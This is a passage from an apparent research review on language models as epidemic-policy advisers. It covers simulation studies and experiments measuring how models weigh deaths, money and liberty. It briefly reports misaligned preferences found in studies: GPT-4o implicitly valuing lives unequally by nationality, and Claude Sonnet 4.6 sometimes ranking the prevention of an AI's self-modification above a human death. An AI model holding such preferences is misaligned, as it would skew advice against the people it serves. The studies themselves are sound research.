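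Memon and colleagues measure neither economic outcomes nor loss of liberty. They account for these only through protocols, based on public health guidance, that limit how strict the measures may be. In 2,640 decisions on the US data, the strictest measures the protocols allowed were hand hygiene in 42% of cases, mild measures in 21% and closures in 37%. The protocols never allowed a full stay-at-home order.

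The language model proposed something outside these limits 41% of the time. Nearly all of those proposals kept masks and testing in place while a wave was receding, which the paper describes as almost no burden. That may be right, but it is a judgment about liberty, since nobody measured the burden. About 2% of all proposals were more serious departures, which the system flags for human approval.

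The lessons also raise a question of fairness. The system sorts them by features of a state, such as its population, access to healthcare, social vulnerability and political leaning. One example is to move from moderate to strict measures in large, Democratic-leaning states with high social vulnerability. Poorer people were less willing to give up rights in the surveys by Alsan and colleagues, so a system that counts only hospitalisations could place the heaviest restrictions on those who object to them most.

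### A language model as mayor

In *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics*, Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan had a language model play Jennifer, the mayor of a city of one million. Each week, the model set a shutdown level from 0 to 100%. They told it to balance public health with economic stability and to keep the city open unless case numbers clearly justified restrictions. They judged it on infections, forecast accuracy and the reduction in transmission, but did not measure economic loss.

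Giving the model a paragraph about how epidemics grow and how people react cut infections by about a third in two versions of the simulated city. In one, people ignore the disease unless the mayor acts. There the better-informed model imposed stronger restrictions earlier and transmission stayed low for longer, so it may simply have traded more closure for fewer cases. In the other, people become cautious on their own, and the average reduction in transmission hardly changed. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan attribute the fall in infections there to faster reactions rather than more restriction, which would be a real improvement.

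Averaging the decisions of ten copies of the model helped only when the copies had the extra paragraph. Without it, infections in the first city rose by about a third.

*EpiPlanAgent* (2025) uses language models to draft whole response plans, and any plan that assigns scarce staff or equipment involves trade-offs. *Neetyabhas* (2026) optimises health and the economy together in a simulation where people make their own choices about protection, but its tests cover only one small community.

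### When fewer infections is not a better policy

Suppose the government in the invented epidemic had chosen policy B, and an AI system then recommended C. A study that counted only deaths would report that the AI had cut them by 57%, from 7,000 to 3,000. But C costs €8 billion more and adds 60 restricted days per person, so it doesn't dominate B. Switching from B to C is a move along the frontier, and whether it is an improvement depends on the weights.

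| System | Goal | Limits | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iannucci and colleagues | Low intensive care load and restriction cost | Four levels, one decision every ten days | Separate figures for income and liberty |
| Trott and colleagues | Few deaths and high output | Each state changes its rules at most every 28 days | Liberty, and differences between residents |
| Shi and colleagues | Slower spread | Total travel stays fixed | The cost of postponed trips |
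| Memon and colleagues | Few hospitalisations | Public health protocols | Income, schooling and liberty |
| Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan | A balance of health and economy | Keep the city open by default | Any measure of economic loss |

Scoring a single outcome can also distort comparisons between AI systems. ADIOS, one of the methods compared with EpiWorld, was trained with a penalty for strict measures. On the Omicron data, it cut hospitalisations by 33%, while EpiWorld cut them by 59%. The comparison counts only hospitalisations, so it leaves out any restrictions ADIOS avoided.

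### Competing with history inside a model

Officials in 2020 had to act before they knew how the virus would behave, but the AI systems often have better information. Shi and colleagues give their language models the number of people who will travel between states in the coming weeks, and fit their simulator to the same months in which they test the policies. Iannucci and colleagues are more careful, and give their system only the intensive care figures up to the day of each decision. But they simulate England with a version of the epidemic model that the system plans with, fitted to the whole period. The system's model is therefore guaranteed to have the right form, while the government's was not.

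Searching for the policy with the highest simulated score also introduces bias, because it tends to find policies whose scores are too high. Suppose a simulator rates 100 equally good policies, and its errors are independent with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The top-rated policy will score about 25 points above the average purely by chance. The historical policy gets no such advantage, because nobody selected it for its score in that simulator.

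Memon and colleagues checked for this by rerunning their COVID-19 policies in a separate simulator. The ranking of the methods stayed the same, and EpiWorld's reduction grew from 22% to 25.5%. This shows that the system wasn't just exploiting errors in its own epidemic model. However, the second simulator produced the data that model was trained on, so both could share mistaken assumptions about how people behave. The 59% reduction on the Omicron data hasn't been checked this way, and according to an appendix to the paper, the epidemic model predicts too many hospitalisations for that wave.

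The length of a simulation also matters. EpiWorld's score covers eight weeks, so if a policy delays an admission until week nine, the score counts it as avoided. The Belgian simulation has the same weakness. Shi and colleagues project their results another 180 days by assuming that infections continue at the average rate of the last two weeks, which increases the reduction to about half. But a state that has had fewer infections has more people left to infect, so its rate may well rise.

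Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan point out that real officials also face courts, lobbyists, elections and late data. If a simulated mayor does better than a real one, part of the reason may be that the simulated mayor doesn't have to persuade anybody.

Retrospective simulations are more useful for comparing methods under the same conditions. The most informative test of EpiWorld replaced the language model with a fixed rule that tightens measures as the epidemic gets worse. The rule and the full system used measures of about the same average strictness, but the rule cut hospitalisations by 21% and the full system by 39%. This suggests that the language model improves the timing and targeting of measures. The paper doesn't give the average strictness of the historical policy, so it's unclear whether better timing and targeting also explain the gains over real governments.

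Simulations can also show when a system will fail. When the researchers took lessons EpiWorld had learned from the Omicron wave and applied them to a simulated first wave, in which hardly anyone was immune, the lessons increased hospitalisations by 12%. An official would want to know that before using the system on a new disease.

### Reporting the other outcomes

Much of the missing information would be easy to report, because the simulators already produce it. Memon and colleagues have a record of every measure their system proposes, so they could count the weeks of closed schools and workplaces under each policy and the historical one. If EpiWorld's policy had fewer hospitalisations and no more closures of any kind, it would dominate the historical policy on those counts. If it instead closed schools for three more weeks, the official would have a trade-off to consider. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan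 could give the average shutdown level beside the number of infections, and Shi and colleagues could report how many trips their system delays and for how long.

The AI Economist study reports deaths, unemployment and payments separately, so a reader can see that the 4.7% gain comes with higher unemployment and almost no direct support, and can reject the policy even while accepting every forecast. Liberty is harder to report because none of these simulators measures what people lose when they must stay at home. Even so, a count of restricted days by state and type of restriction would let officials see who bears the burden.

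## Tests of the trade-offs language models make

Researchers infer how much weight a language model gives to different outcomes from the choices it makes, much as they do with people in surveys. They ask the model to choose between two outcomes, repeat this thousands of times with different pairs, and look for the weights that best fit the answers.

### From forced choices to exchange rates

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. Each prompt asked which outcome the model would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. The researchers usually asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options, because models sometimes favour whichever comes first.

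They turned the answers into exchange rates in three steps:

1. They assumed that each outcome has an average value to the model, plus noise that varies from one answer to the next, and fitted the values that best predict the choices. If the combined noise has a standard deviation of 1, a model that picks X over Y 84% of the time values X one unit more than Y.
2. For outcomes that come in quantities, such as lives saved in a country, they fitted the curve value = a × ln(N) + b, where N is the quantity.
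3. They found the quantities of two goods that have the same value.

Suppose the curve is ln(N) for lives in one country and ln(N) + 2.3 for lives in another. One life in the second country has a value of 2.3, and so do ten lives in the first, because ln(10) is about 2.3. The exchange rate is therefore ten to one.

Mazeika and colleagues found roughly this rate for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which would trade about 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life. They note that asking the model directly may produce a denial of any such preference. The rate wouldn't affect a choice between policies B and C, which concern the same population, but it could affect advice on exporting vaccines or closing a border.

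An adviser couldn't simply put these values into a weighted sum. On a logarithmic curve, going from 10 lives saved to 20 adds as much value as going from 1,000 to 2,000, whereas a weighted sum counts every life saved equally. If the curves for two countries have different slopes, the exchange rate between them also changes with the number of lives at stake.

The fitted values predicted choices better in larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were cyclic, with X preferred to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Larger models also chose more decisively, which Mazeika and colleagues take as a sign that the models' preferences are becoming complete. A forced choice is weak evidence for that, because a model would have to answer "A" or "B" even if the two options were incommensurable for it.

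One of their examples illustrates the difficulty. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that "always A" is the model's way of expressing indifference. They average the answers across the two orders, which gives an even split, and the fitted values of the two options are equal.

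Under the small-improvement test, if GPT-4o were exactly indifferent at $3,000, it should take the money at $3,100. If it kept answering "A" at every sum from $2,000 to $6,000, neither option would be better anywhere in that range, as with incommensurable options. It might also just be ignoring small differences in money. Averaging produces an even split either way, so the fitted values don't show which case holds, though the raw answers might.

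### The same choice in a different task

A model's exchange rates should stay the same from one request to the next if they are to serve as an adviser's weights. Mazeika and colleagues found that the rankings hardly changed when they translated their questions into other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or inserted unrelated software logs.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, June 2026) varied the task in which models chose between outcomes. In four versions, the researchers told a model that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and that it had to choose one of two options to complete the work. A fifth version had no task. They tested five models, from a small Llama to Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 50 outcomes that included deaths averted in seven world regions, sums of money and the shutdown of an AI. Each model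 made 122,500 choices, covering every pair in both orders, with ten repeats in each of the five versions. The models could reason briefly before answering, but the general pattern was the same when they had to answer at once.

The broad order of the outcomes was stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between tasks, but about 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five versions was 2.47 times the lowest. This ratio was smallest for the small Llama, at 1.69, and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 3.68. The median ratio for exchange rates between money and human life was 1.89.

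A shift of that size can change a recommendation. Suppose an adviser values a death at €3 million and a restricted day at €10 when it drafts a news article. It would recommend B for the invented country. If it valued a death 1.89 times as highly when writing a school essay, at about €5.7 million, it would recommend C, even though the forecasts were the same and nobody had told it to value lives differently.

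Unlike Mazeika and colleagues, Trhlik and colleagues define an exchange rate by setting the value of "no change" to zero and dividing the value of one outcome by that of another. This ratio becomes very large when the second value is close to zero, which may explain some of the most extreme shifts they report. The median is less affected. Trhlik and colleagues also can't tell whether a new task changes the model's preferences or its guess about what the user wants, though the effect is the same for an official who receives the advice.

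In six of the seven regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death when it was writing a school essay. It did so in two regions when writing a video script and in none in the other versions.

Information about the user can also shift a model's exchange rates. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had language models choose between hotel rooms 240 times, then used a logit model, as researchers do with surveys of people, to estimate what the language models would pay for each feature. The implied prices rose when the user was a business traveller whose company was paying, and fell when the user was a student on a budget. This is sensible for a travel assistant, but a policy adviser that guessed its user's priorities in the same way might weight deaths differently for a finance ministry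 and a health ministry, even if neither had stated a weight.

Reusens and colleagues also tried several smaller models and had to discard the results. These models often picked the first option whatever it was, and some appeared to prefer higher prices. The formula still produced exchange rates for them, so an exchange rate doesn't prove that a model was making trade-offs.

### Kidney patients who differ in several ways

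Researchers can compare models' choices about scarce medical treatment with those of people who answered similar questions. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to choose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, how much they drank before their diagnosis, or how many family members depended on them.

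Models mostly agreed with people when one patient was younger or drank less and the two were otherwise alike. They diverged from people when they had to weigh one attribute against another. In a second experiment, with 28 pairs of patients, people usually favoured the young but made exceptions when a younger patient drank heavily and had a serious illness. Two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient every time. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker, whatever the patients' ages and health.

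A model that always puts one attribute first will not trade it for any amount of the others, just as someone who always puts liberty before health will not give up any liberty for better health. A formula fitted to the model's choices would misrepresent this as a very large weight. The priorities also depended on how the questions were presented. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking first when they could see their earlier answers, but age first when each question came on its own.

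Dickerson and colleagues then added the option of flipping a coin. People chose it fairly evenly across the scenarios, while the models rarely did. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but still much less than people did. Replacing the coin with "both patients deserve the kidney", "neither patient deserves the kidney", "both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference overall.

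The models were also very consistent without the coin. Across the 14 basic scenarios, 17% of people's answers went against the majority, while the figure for each model was between 0.2% and 6%. But the 17% comes from different people disagreeing, and one person asked 60 times might be just as consistent as a model. The coin is better evidence about hesitation, because each person who chose it declined to pick a patient.

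### Training models on people's choices

Dickerson and colleagues also tried to teach four smaller models to hesitate. They used kidney decisions by 132 people, training on 30 from each person and testing on the other 10. Qwen-3-14B performed best.

| Options in the test | Correct predictions before training | Correct predictions after training |
|---|---|---|
| Two patients | 58% | 77% |
| Two patients or a coin flip | 45% | 66% |

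A simple decision tree fitted to the same data did about as well. None of the four models chose to flip a coin before training. Afterwards they often did, but more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. This supports Wang's doubt that developers could easily train a model to recognise hard choices.

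Mazeika and colleagues used similar training to replace a model's values with those of a simulated citizens' assembly. Another language model played six Americans with profiles from census data and voted as each of them on every question. If four of the six chose an option, the model was trained to choose it 67% of the time. The training reduced political bias, but it also turned disagreement between citizens into uncertainty in one model's choices, so six people who are all certain but split four to two would look the same as one person with a mild preference.

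### Kidney patients who differ only in a past habit

In August 2026, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, three of the researchers behind the kidney study, reported an apparently opposite result in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*. They described two kidney patients who were alike except that Patient B had smoked, drunk heavily or abused drugs. Patient B had since stopped and had the same prospects as Patient A. Respondents could give the kidney to either patient or decide randomly.

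Among people, 68% gave the kidney to Patient A, who had no such habit, and about 29% chose to decide randomly. The 12 models, some tested both with and without reasoning, chose to decide randomly in 83% of trials. In a related test, models held patients as responsible for their habits as people did (4.43 and 4.42 out of 5), but judged it much more unfair to allocate the kidney on that basis (5.6 out of 7, against 3.9 for people).

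The wording of the third option explains little of this. In a follow-up with five of the models, the share choosing it was 79% for "decide randomly", 74% for "flip a coin", 78% for "leave it to chance" and 59% for "decline to choose". The format of the test mattered more. When the models answered each question without seeing earlier questions and answers, the share that chose randomly fell from 83% to 64%.

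Hosseini and colleagues attribute the conflict with the earlier study to differences between the patients. Models readily choose when patients differ in age or health, but most do not treat past behaviour as a reason to choose. In the earlier study, when models were given each question separately, Gemini 1.5 Pro always flipped a coin in two scenarios, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 always did so in one. This fits the explanation, because the patients in all of these scenarios differed only in how much they drank.

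A model can choose a lottery without treating the patients as incommensurable. A lottery is the usual way to choose between people with equal claims, and most of the models appear to rate these claims as equal. A simple test would be to give one patient a slightly better chance of recovery. If a model then always chose that patient, it would have rated the two as equal before. If it kept choosing the lottery, it might have difficulty comparing them, or it might be following a principle that small differences in prognosis shouldn't decide who lives.

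The models' disagreement with people could matter in an epidemic. A hospital short of ventilators might ask whether patients who refused a vaccine should get them last. If people judge that refusal as they judge smoking, many would say yes, while most of these models would probably recommend treating everyone alike. Neither answer is simply an error, but an official should know that the model's recommendation favors one side of a moral disagreement.

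### Expensive treatment for rare diseases

*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026), another study from August 2026, comes closer to a decision about a health budget. It gave 11 models 208 cases about patients with rare diseases. Each case had two defensible actions that served different values: the patient's benefit, the avoidance of harm, the patient's own choice, or justice. The models had to answer "A" or "B" without explanation.

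When one action served justice, the models chose it in 57% to 70% of cases. Most of these choices reflected what Zhao and colleagues call equal resource distribution. They define it as asking whether a therapy costing, say, $2 million a year is justifiable when it takes a disproportionate share of a limited budget. The lottery in the kidney study gives each patient an equal chance of treatment, whereas equal distribution of a budget may mean refusing one patient an expensive treatment so that others get their share.

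Zhao and colleagues conclude that models favour equal shares over medical need. Their cases, however, set justice against the patient's benefit or own choice, rather than equal shares against the greatest need. The small number of need-based choices may partly reflect how often the cases offered that option.

They also report that models deferred to whoever was in charge. In three GPT models, the odds of choosing the action that respected the patient's wishes were 5.7 times as high when an individual made the decision as when a committee did. But of these models' 357 answers to cases with a justice option, 324 were about a committee's decision. When a committee decided, the alternative to respecting the patient's wishes was therefore usually justice, which the models tended to choose, while for individuals it was almost always an option the models favored less. The effect of naming a committee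 may be much smaller than a 5.7-fold difference in odds.

### When models decide and when they don't

In a fourth health study, *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable recommendations, and put them to 12 models and 25 American doctors. In 24 cases, neither recommendation had the support of more than 70% of the doctors. Each model answered every case ten times. A typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times in 82% of cases, and it was no less consistent in the cases that divided the doctors.

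The researchers then removed the instruction to choose. The models could now decline, but about 99% of their responses still recommended one option.

| Study | How the options differed | Alternative to choosing | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dickerson and colleagues | Age, drinking and dependents | Flip a coin | Picked a patient |
| Hosseini and colleagues | A past habit | Decide randomly | Decided randomly |
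| Zhao and colleagues | The value each action served | None | Picked the action that served justice |
| Chandak and colleagues | The values each recommendation served | None, then freedom to decline | Recommended one option |

Models therefore choose between options when the options differ in a way that they treat as a legitimate reason, even if doctors disagree about how much it should count. If the only difference is one they reject as a reason, and the question offers a lottery, they choose the lottery. Policies B and C differ in deaths, income and liberty, which are all legitimate reasons, so a language model asked "B or C?" will probably name one, however hard the choice is.

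### Mentioning several views and recommending one

Researchers who want models to reflect disagreement distinguish several ways to do it. One is "Overton pluralism", in which a model presents the full range of reasonable answers to a question. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views acceptable in public debate.) This is close to giving an official several options instead of one.

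*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends two measures. Coverage is the share of the views people support that appear in the model's answer, and validity is the share of the views in the answer that people support. The same measures could score a list of policies against the frontier. In the invented country, policies A, B, C and E are on the frontier. An adviser that listed B, C and D would have a coverage of 50%, because it included two of those four, and a validity of 67%, because two of its three suggestions are on the frontier. If only coverage were measured, an adviser could score 100% by listing every policy, including the dominated ones.

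Someone still has to decide which answers belong in the reference set. For opinions, that means deciding whose views count as reasonable. For policies, the frontier provides a set automatically, but it can include options that hardly anyone would support, such as the extremely costly policy F.

A model that avoids taking sides doesn't necessarily present more views. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports that Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who built a test of Overton pluralism, found a moderate negative correlation between a model's political neutrality and its coverage of different views. A middle-ground answer may leave out the positions on both sides.

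Chandak and colleagues tested a narrower question, whether models mentioned the values on each side of a dilemma. On average, the models mentioned 86% of these values, counting both sides equally, before recommending one option. An official who asked such a model about closing schools might read a fair account of the harm to children and the lives at stake, followed by a recommendation to close the schools. The account would help the official challenge the recommendation, but it wouldn't show how much weight the model had given each consideration or how close the decision was.

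The recommendation would also depend on which model the government had bought. Chandak and colleagues estimated how much priority each model gave to four values, based on its choices. Four models gave the patient's autonomy between 6% and 13% of the total, compared with 44% for the doctors as a group. These estimates are rough, since the top value changed for half of the models when other doctors reclassified which values each option served. However, the ranking of models by their distance from the doctors stayed largely the same.

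Consulting several models could expose some of this variation, much as a conflict between scoring formulas signals a hard choice in Wang's ensemble. But Wang's formulas cover a range of weights that someone has judged permissible, whereas a panel of commercial models covers only the weightings their developers happened to produce. If all the models recommended B, the official still would not know whether every reasonable set of weights favours B.

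### From patients to populations

The kidney, rare-disease and clinical studies concern individual patients, so their results may not carry over to policy for a whole population. A lottery for a kidney gives each patient a chance, but a coin toss between B and C gives everyone in the country the same policy, so a model that recommends lotteries for patients might not recommend one here. Autonomy in the clinical cases means a patient's say over their own treatment, which is different from the freedom to leave home during a curfew. The scale also differs, so a model's choice between two patients reveals little about how it would weigh 4,000 deaths against 600 million restricted days.

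The studies that include money and larger numbers have a different limitation. Mazeika and colleagues presented models with 150 American policy proposals in areas such as healthcare and education. The answers show which proposals a model prefers, but not how many deaths it would accept to keep schools open for another month.

Many of the tested models are also out of date. The ten-to-one rate for American and Japanese lives was measured in GPT-4o, and the kidney study that found little indecision used models of the same generation. Hosseini and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but developers have since released successors to those too. The exact numbers probably don't apply to current models.

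Differences between weaker and stronger models are a better guide, and they give little reason to expect these problems to disappear. Hosseini and colleagues analysed the reasoning of five of their configurations and found that the lightweight ones decided randomly in 72% of trials and the most capable in 98%, so the more capable ones were further from people's answers. Trhlik and colleagues found that the smallest of their five models was the least sensitive to a change of task and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the most, but five models are too few to establish a trend.

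A more relevant test would give a model the figures for B and C in a cabinet briefing and let it answer that B is better, that C is better, that they are equally good, that neither is better, or that it isn't sure. The researchers would then lower the deaths under C by ten, or by a hundred, and ask again. Answering "neither is better" both times would be consistent with a hard choice, but repeating "equally good" would be a contradiction. The researchers could also put the figures in a press release and a speech to parliament to check whether the answer depends on the type of document.

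## Experiments on how people use recommendations and options

Whether an adviser names policy B or lists four policies matters only if it changes what people decide. It might not if officials carefully checked every recommendation. Much of the research therefore looks at over-reliance (following wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice).

### Evidence for and against each option

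In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed that AI systems should support people's own reasoning without necessarily recommending anything. The system may filter out unlikely options, and the person then picks an option to examine and asks for the evidence for and against it. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) gives the example of a skin complaint, where the system might leave three possible diagnoses and list the evidence for and against each. A frontier also removes some options and leaves the choice to the user, but the choice between B and C depends on values, unlike a patient's diagnosis, which is a matter of fact.

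In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on 302 people, who judged whether house prices were low, medium or high. Everyone saw six features of each house and got one of three kinds of help from a prediction model. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probabilities people give and the truth, so a lower score is better.

| What people saw | Brier score | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right |
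|---|---|---|---|
| The prediction and the evidence for it | 0.290 | 74% | 18% |
| That evidence without the prediction | 0.295 | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence on all three prices | 0.267 | 53% | 24% |

People who saw evidence on every option made better judgments and took no longer. But Le and colleagues chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them, which favours any format that makes people trust the model less. If the percentages in the table stayed the same, showing the prediction would lead to fewer total reliance errors, counting both kinds, once the model was right more than about 76% of the time. The evidence also misled people about one house. It all pointed to a medium price, and all the participants chose medium, but the true price was high. A frontier built on bad forecasts could mislead officials in the same way.

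*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no improvement. In the experiment, 375 people in Germany read 20 facts about each of four strangers and estimated the probability that each earned more than the median. One group had no help. The others got a recommendation, evidence for and against, both, or evidence that appeared only when they clicked a button. The last format is closest to Miller's proposal, and its users had the worst average Brier score, 0.230, compared with 0.173 for people who saw only a recommendation and 0.200 for people with no help. However, the differences between groups could be due to chance.

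The evidence added 10 to 16 seconds to each judgment. Only 63% of the people who had to click to see the evidence opened all of it. People with any kind of AI help also mentioned fewer facts when they explained their estimates, two or fewer on average compared with three for people without help. Withholding the verdict evidently doesn't guarantee that people think harder, and an official might glance at a frontier and pick an option in the middle.

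Kornowicz's model was right about 15 of the 20 people in the pool (75%), close to the 76% break-even point in the other experiment. That may partly explain the conflicting results, though the tasks also differed. Kornowicz also describes earlier findings that people classified images more accurately when shown a shortlist of the most likely answers, and that making people ask or wait for a recommendation reduced over-reliance but did not improve their decisions.

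### Investors and factory managers

Choosing investments is closer to choosing a policy, because it involves trading return against risk and sensible people can reach different answers. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 21 people, most of them experienced investors, build a portfolio from 31 funds for a cautious 40-year-old. Each person used two assistants in random order. One recommended funds to add or remove, and the other asked people to write down their plan and reasons, then inserted comments about gaps in their reasoning.

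| | Recommending assistant | Commenting assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Funds examined, out of 31 | 13 | 20 |
| Confident before seeing the result | 86% | 67% |
| Satisfied after seeing it | 43% | 67% |

With the recommending assistant, 45% of trades came directly from its suggestions. With the commenting assistant, 23% of trades differed from the person's original plan. Portfolios became more diversified with both assistants. The commenting assistant led to slightly more diversification across countries, and the recommending assistant to slightly more across sectors. Eleven people preferred the recommending assistant and ten preferred the commenting one.

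The drop from 86% to 43% is weak evidence of overconfidence, because the sample is tiny and satisfaction depended on fund prices that the researchers had invented. The recommending assistant also suggested several funds to combine, so the experiment does not compare one answer with several. It does suggest that people explore less when they start from a recommendation. People who had already worked out a detailed plan tended to ignore the commenting assistant, and one admitted to treating its comments as noise. Options probably help a cabinet most before ministers have committed to a plan.

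In May 2026, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, reported an experiment with 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries. Half the comparison was a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and the other half was a dashboard of charts and filters. Both gave access to the same simulated factory data, and each manager used only one of them for three tasks:

1. Find the day in May on which the factory consumed the most energy.
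2. Choose the cutting machine that would benefit most from an automatic power-down feature, and a second choice.
3. Send three specialist crews to three machines, each from a different family of machines.

| Task | Accuracy with chatbot | Accuracy with dashboard | Seconds with chatbot | Seconds with dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 81 | 118 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 209 | 181 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 380 | 339 |

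Average accuracy across the tasks did not differ significantly between the chatbot (0.756) and the dashboard (0.730), but the chatbot's accuracy advantage shrank significantly between the first task and the third. Managers found the work less demanding with the chatbot, but that advantage also fell by more than half. They were no more willing to act on the chatbot's information alone than on the dashboard's, though they were more willing to act on it after checking it with another tool.

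Figliè and colleagues suggest that a chart keeps many facts visible at once, while a chatbot user has to remember earlier answers or scroll back. This is a reason to give officials a table of policies even if they can also ask questions about it. But the hardest task always came last, so practice and tiredness may also have affected the results.

### Judging a choice that has no correct answer

The low scores on the third task could be a sign of information overload. Figliè and colleagues cite the common view that more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. But the scores depend on what the researchers counted as correct. To rank machines for the maintenance crew, they gave 40% of the weight to lost availability, 40% to downtime, 15% to alarms and 5% to how heavily the machine was used. The managers saw a list of indicators to check but not these weights,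 so a manager who reasonably thought frequent alarms were the best warning of a breakdown would have lost marks.

Figliè and colleagues acknowledge this and advise reading accuracy as agreement with their scoring model. The same problem would invalidate a test of policy advice. If researchers valued a death at €3 million and a restricted day at €10, they would mark B as correct and C as a mistake, so the format that recommended B would automatically score best.

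Researchers could run a fairer test by showing officials the five policies for the invented country and counting how many choose D, the dominated one. This test needs no weights. But officials who see only the frontier can't fail it, because D isn't on the frontier. The test also can't assess choices among A, B, C and E, and an official might choose D for a good reason that the table omits, such as keeping primary schools open.

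Researchers can also ask people for their priorities first, then check whether their choices match. An official who values avoiding a death at €4 million or more and a restricted day at €10 should prefer C to the other policies. If the same official then chooses B, the advice may have confused them, or they may have changed their mind for good reasons, so it would help to ask why. Officials can state a range instead of exact values. If that range permits both B and C, either choice is consistent, so researchers don't mark officials down for finding the decision hard.

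Experiments could also measure whether people can justify their choice, including what they gave up for it. Reviewers who don't know which form of advice each person received could check these explanations, giving accuracy more weight than eloquence. Having to explain a decision may change it. Le and colleagues asked a separate group of 95 people their questions about reasoning, because they expected the questions to make people engage more with the task. A government might welcome that effect, even though it complicates an experiment.

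### Priorities stated in words

Most officials would find it easier to describe their priorities than to give a price per death. In *LISTEN to Your Preferences*, Jovine, Ye and colleagues (2025) use such descriptions to pick one option from a long list. They tested their method, LISTEN, on flights, headphones and 4,938 university exam timetables, all on the frontier. Nobody could compare that many timetables by hand, and Jovine and colleagues warn that inspecting many options can cause fatigue and poor decisions.

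LISTEN has two versions. In one, a language model turns the description into weights, then repeatedly looks at the option with the best weighted sum and revises the weights. In the other, the model picks a winner from each of several random batches and then chooses among the winners.

The version with weights did worse when people had firm limits. The headphone shopper had a strict budget and a list of required features. When the researchers removed these limits from the description, the weighted version did much better, while the tournament did about equally well either way. A weighted sum could similarly let other benefits outweigh a minister's limit on school closures.

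For each set of options, one experienced person wrote the priorities and ranked 11 to 16 favourites, which served as the correct answers. Four other people read the same priorities and searched the options. Their top choices were often not among the first person's favourites. A written description of priorities therefore leaves many trade-offs unspecified, and the person or machine interpreting it has to decide how much of one goal to give up for another.

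LISTEN returns a single option, so the user doesn't see how the model filled in what the user left unspecified. It could easily show a few of the tournament's batch winners as well. These would still come from a small sample. The main tests used 24 batches of 32, so any one of the 4,938 timetables had only about a 14% chance of entering the tournament. For policy advice, it would be safer to remove options that break a stated limit first and then sample from the rest.

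### Conversations that shift priorities

Checking choices against stated priorities also assumes that the advice doesn't change those priorities. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested this assumption in September 2026 with 200 American adults. Participants wrote advice for people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay. After each dilemma, they filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

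For the second dilemma, three groups first talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had told the models to act as thinking partners, without recommending anything or promoting any value. A fourth group read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. Compared with this group, the three groups that talked with a model moved towards personal goals and away from social ones by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. The change came mainly from values such as achievement and power. By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the difference had disappeared.

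The shift is modest, between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations, but it could matter if a minister decides straight after a conversation. How favourably people rated the models did not predict how far their values shifted. The conversations took about four minutes longer than reading the summary, so the extra time spent thinking might explain the result. Rahman and colleagues did not score which course of action people advised, so it's unclear whether the shift changed any decisions. The results also don't show which way a minister's priorities would move between preventing deaths and protecting liberty.

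An adviser that never recommends anything may still influence the weights officials assign. Officials could write down their priorities before they talk to a language model and look at them again the next day. Reading a fixed table of options first would also give them something to compare with the conversation.

### From volunteers to ministers

None of these experiments compared a single recommended policy with a frontier, and most of the participants were volunteers working alone for small rewards. The factory managers most resemble officials, but their largest possible bonus was £1.50. Ministers decide in groups and rely on staff to read the details. They also have to defend the result in public, which may lead them to examine the options more carefully or to use a recommendation to avoid responsibility for the choice.

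Some of the drawbacks would hardly matter in government. A cabinet could easily spare an extra 16 seconds per judgment, or the nine extra minutes that investors spent with the commenting assistant. Miller meant the proposal for important decisions that people make rarely, and closing schools fits that description. The effect of real urgency is harder to predict. Figliè and colleagues limited their tasks to between 3 and 10 minutes, but hid the clock so that it wouldn't add pressure.

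Reicherts and colleagues describe a study of pilots that may be a better guide to urgent decisions. It compared recommendations with continuous support, which highlighted useful information, such as constraints at nearby airports, while the pilots were still thinking. The pilots accepted this support more readily than recommendations and over-relied on it less. They decided faster when they had both. A minister with an hour to decide might likewise do best with a short frontier and a provisional recommendation with its weights shown.

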